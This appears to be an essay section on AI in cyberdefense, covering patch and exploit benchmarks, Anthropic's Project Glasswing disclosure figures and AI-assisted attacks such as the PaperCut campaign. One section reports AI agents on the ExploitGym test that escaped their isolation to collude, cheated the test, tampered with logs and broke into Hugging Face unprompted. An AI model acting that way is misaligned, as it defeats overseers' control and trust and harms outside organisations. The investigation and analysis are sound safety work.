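*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on both attack and defense. It used 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and set three tasks for each: find a flaw without being told about it, exploit a described flaw, and patch a described flaw. Agents had three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Find | Exploit | Patch |
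|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

The coding products look much better at defense than attack, but the custom agents, which run versions of the same models, do not. This is probably because the products come with tools for editing files, which help more with writing patches than with writing exploits. How much better a model looks at defense therefore depends partly on the software around it. The patches were also checked against only one exploit per flaw, plus tests that the program still works, so some of the 90% counted as successful may be wrong in the ways that Shen and colleagues later found.

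Patching from a description also skips finding the flaw, which was the hardest step for these agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) included that step in *CWE-bench*. They planted flaws in real programs to create 250 tasks, and told agents what kinds of attacker to expect but not what was wrong, where, or how many places needed fixing. A repair counted only if it blocked the test exploits and kept the program working. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 67% of the time, and solved 79% of tasks at least once in four attempts. The much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt, at a cost of about four cents each.

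These scores suggest considerable progress since 2025, although planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones in *BountyBench*. The 79% also overstates how useful the result is to a defender, because the benchmark uses an answer key to pick out the one good repair in four, and a defender has no such key. Team Atlanta partly substituted for the key by having a model compare several agents' patches and choose one, which usually did better than the best single agent.

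Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also explain why researchers have tested attack more than defense. Researchers can confirm that an exploit works by running it, but a patch that stops one exploit may leave other routes open or break the program. Attack is therefore easier to measure, and probably easier to train for.

### What the tests mean for the clearly defensive rule

Unlike detectors, repair systems need some of the attacker's skills. Only three of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could attempt a patch without first producing an input that triggered the flaw. Checking a patch properly takes more of these inputs. Shen and colleagues generated a median of 33 extra inputs per flaw by fuzzing around the original crash. Researchers who refused to build anything that triggers flaws would write worse patches and have more trouble identifying the bad ones.

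Tests of repair tools could still stop short of building complete attacks. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but turning it into control of a machine usually takes further work. DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, had centred on exploitation. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams needed only an input that triggered the flaw, and a patch earned three times as many points. This is a reasonable limit for testing repair tools, though for some flaws the triggering input is already close to an attack.

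AI companies have another way to separate defensive from offensive use, which is to have their models refuse some requests. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on hacking puzzles and on investigating break-ins. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the puzzles in 106 of 117 attempts and the investigations in none of 93. But DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused none of the puzzles and solved 86% of them. Refusals can keep one company's model mostly defensive, but an attacker can still use a different model.

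### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests have no attacker who responds to the defense. The attacks in a recorded log cannot change when a detector flags them, and no intruder tries to get around a new patch. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports an exception, in which AI agents attacked and defended systems in live contests. Defenders successfully patched 54% of the time, while attackers gained initial access 28% of the time. But defenders succeeded only 24% of the time if their system also had to stay available, and 15% if they had to keep out every intruder. Neither of these rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

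The repair tests also use software that is easier to repair because it comes with source code and automatic tests. Much of the equipment in hospitals and power stations is old and heavily customised, and its owners often struggle to test a patch or cannot install one at all. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to analyse medical devices because the devices' software usually comes only in compiled form, which language models read poorly.

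Contests leave out the people who must approve a fix. The finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Shen and colleagues cite figures from Google's Project Zero showing that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021. Someone must also give a tool access to a system before it can propose a patch. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission.

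## What real attacks and repairs show

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using AI on a large scale to find bugs in software in daily use. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search important software for vulnerabilities. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits*). Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and keeps a public count of what became of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by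 Coopersmith (2026) that reproduces the count as it stood in May.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The 94% includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that are unlikely to be fixed by maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and replied to 3,635. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

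The 12% reflects a single point in time, and there are good reasons to expect it to rise. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so many of the newer reports were still within that period. Anthropic also misses some fixes because maintainers often release them without an announcement. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count also excludes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. However, a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if nobody installs it.

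But delay cannot explain the whole gap. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and more than five months later it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws still had no known patch. Some of the rest were presumably false alarms or had fixes that Anthropic missed. Still, the known patches fall well short of the complete patching that defenders need to benefit once attackers have the same tools.

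*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and accepted part of the criticism, but thought another part rested on a misreading. The ledger lists only 7,349 findings and gives their details in stages, which may be why it contains fewer fixes than the headline count of 629.

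Outsiders cannot settle such disputes while most of the details are secret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand", and objected to being asked to trust Anthropic. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The ledger partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, which lets people check later that the details have not changed. But a hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious, and outsiders cannot check that until the details are published.

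Repair goes faster when the people who receive the reports are paid to maintain the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox is also open source, so having paid staff probably matters more than whether the code is public. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic did not say how many flaws those businesses left unpatched, so this result can't be compared with the 12%. It also did not say how many of the patches were correct, which matters because many incorrect patches passed the usual checks in controlled tests.

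Volunteers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports when Glasswing began. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Models now write patches, a hope expressed in the 2021 paper, but people still have to check and release them. Companies have begun to take on some of that work. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one example, a programme run by an IBM subsidiary.

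### What attackers have done with AI

The number of vulnerabilities made public each month roughly doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported by Greig (2026), in *Google*. More disclosures can help defenders, who cannot fix flaws they don't know about. But attackers also exploited 141 different vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

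Google attributed the increase mainly to flaws that were already public, not to a surge in zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) described the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as normal for recent years. According to the September report, attackers might find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for new flaws. If so, users need to install each published fix before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

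A defensive discovery can set off that race, as happened when an AI research agent, working on its own, found a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of hackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more were doing so within a week. Finding it was probably still worthwhile, because an attacker might otherwise have found it first and kept it secret, but only customers who patched within days benefited.

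PaperCut, a maker of software for managing office printers, had a similar experience on a larger scale. It issued emergency patches on August 27, 2026, according to SC Media. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the same flaws with the help of AI. The security firm GreyNoise, which was watching the attacker's server, reported what followed:

- The attacker broke into a first real victim in just under four hours.
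- Hundreds of AI agents then broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.
- At one point they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.
- They gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations.

GreyNoise concluded that ordinary precautions still work against AI attackers, and it saw a web firewall stop the agents in at least one case. The figure of 12 supports this less than it seems to, because the attacker had not yet followed up every break-in. Almost half of the 440 systems were in education. That fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that cheap attacks would reach organisations that hackers used to ignore, although GreyNoise thinks education's share mostly reflects who buys PaperCut.

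The other half of the prediction, that AI would let unskilled people become hackers, is less clearly true. The PaperCut attacker was already experienced. GreyNoise had been following the attacker's server since July because of attacks on other products, and the attacker had hacking tools and a list of countries left over from earlier campaigns. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that used a chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, but the group had been compromising software suppliers for months. In both cases AI mainly replaced labour. Anthropic reached a similar view of an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025. The spies used about as many techniques as moderately skilled hackers do, and the campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated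 the work.

*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, describes the closest thing to an unskilled attack. After a single human prompt, an AI agent chose targets, looked for weaknesses and launched attacks. Ordinary good configuration stopped it. So a person can now start a campaign with very little effort, but there is little evidence yet that they can succeed against a competent defender. The evidence is also changing quickly. According to SC Media, Google concluded in 2025 that attackers' use of AI was mostly experimental. *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had caught criminals preparing a mass attack with an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

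### AI agents that attacked without being told to

The PaperCut attacker told the agents to leave 28 countries alone, but they broke into organisations in several of those countries. GreyNoise does not know why. A more serious case had already happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can build exploits. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from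 one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Roughly 700 worked together towards goals that none could have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the entire test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have been aiming for a good score, which is a far more limited goal than seizing power, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

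This is the strongest evidence from the field that defenses should be ready for AI systems that attack on their own initiative. But OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so they were already trying to break into things, and their behavior may not show much about how agents doing office work would act. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. Still, these agents were far from superintelligent, so ordinary defenses should have been useful against them, and the operation went on for days anyway.

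The attempt to tamper with logs matters for building detectors because an AI developer has to keep the logs where its own agents cannot reach them. The developer also has to watch for outgoing attacks as well as incoming ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors listed tools for noticing when software sends data it should not, and this incident is a strong case for building them and for starting with AI developers.

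### Is the work still neglected?

In 2022, when AI companies dedicated little money to cyberdefense, Hendrycks and Woodside gave it their highest rating for neglectedness. OpenAI set up a $1 million grant fund for AI in cyberdefense in June 2023, and DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge that August. By 2026 the funding and the number of organisations involved had grown a great deal. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners, and The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the company later added roughly 150 more, including organisations in energy, water and health care. Google has its own agents, Big Sleep and CodeMender, for finding and repairing flaws.

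In January 2026 Anthropic described a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that used AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers could find them. This project is more relevant to the argument from war than most commercial security work is.

It would be hard to give the search for vulnerabilities three dots for neglectedness today. The companies doing most of it sell AI models or security products, as critics of the recommendation would have expected. Repair is more neglected, particularly for widely used software that nobody owns. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from an industry foundation for open-source security, argues that recent flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, show the need for sustained investment as well as fixes. Anthropic is supporting the foundation's Alpha-Omega project,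 which will help maintainers sort through bug reports. Anthropic also says it will gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches to users.

### The clearly defensive rule in practice

OpenAI's 2023 grants followed a rule much like the clearly defensive one, because the company said it would not consider offensive projects. Glasswing does not follow that rule, since Mythos Preview can also build exploits for the flaws it finds. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, it found a flaw and built an attack that would have let someone impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Building the attack helped defenders by showing that the report deserved attention before others, which overworked maintainers need to know.

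Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the rule, now does this kind of work. He moved from Google to Anthropic in 2025, and in February 2026 he and colleagues there reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In April they measured how well models could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A company can use such measurements to judge when a model has become too dangerous to release freely, but it can get them only by having the model attack something, which the 2021 rule, read strictly, would have forbidden.

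Anthropic instead controls who gets the model. In May 2026 it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos, and it kept them from the public while giving vetted defenders access first. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its other models without some of the usual restrictions. Controlling access this way is close to Newman's proposal to give defenders a head start, and it suits repair tools better than the 2021 rule does.

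The number of patched flaws suggests that open-source projects have used only part of their head start. That head start also depends on attackers having nothing comparable. The PaperCut attacker ran the agents on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so American companies' limits on who could use their best models did not protect those 395 organisations.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, still calls for AI developers to protect their model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. But it also describes a form of deterrence that fits awkwardly with the original recommendation. In it, states hold back from a dangerous race for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their projects, starting with cyberattacks. This deterrence works only if a capable state can still attack the projects, so a defense good enough to keep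 everyone out would remove it.
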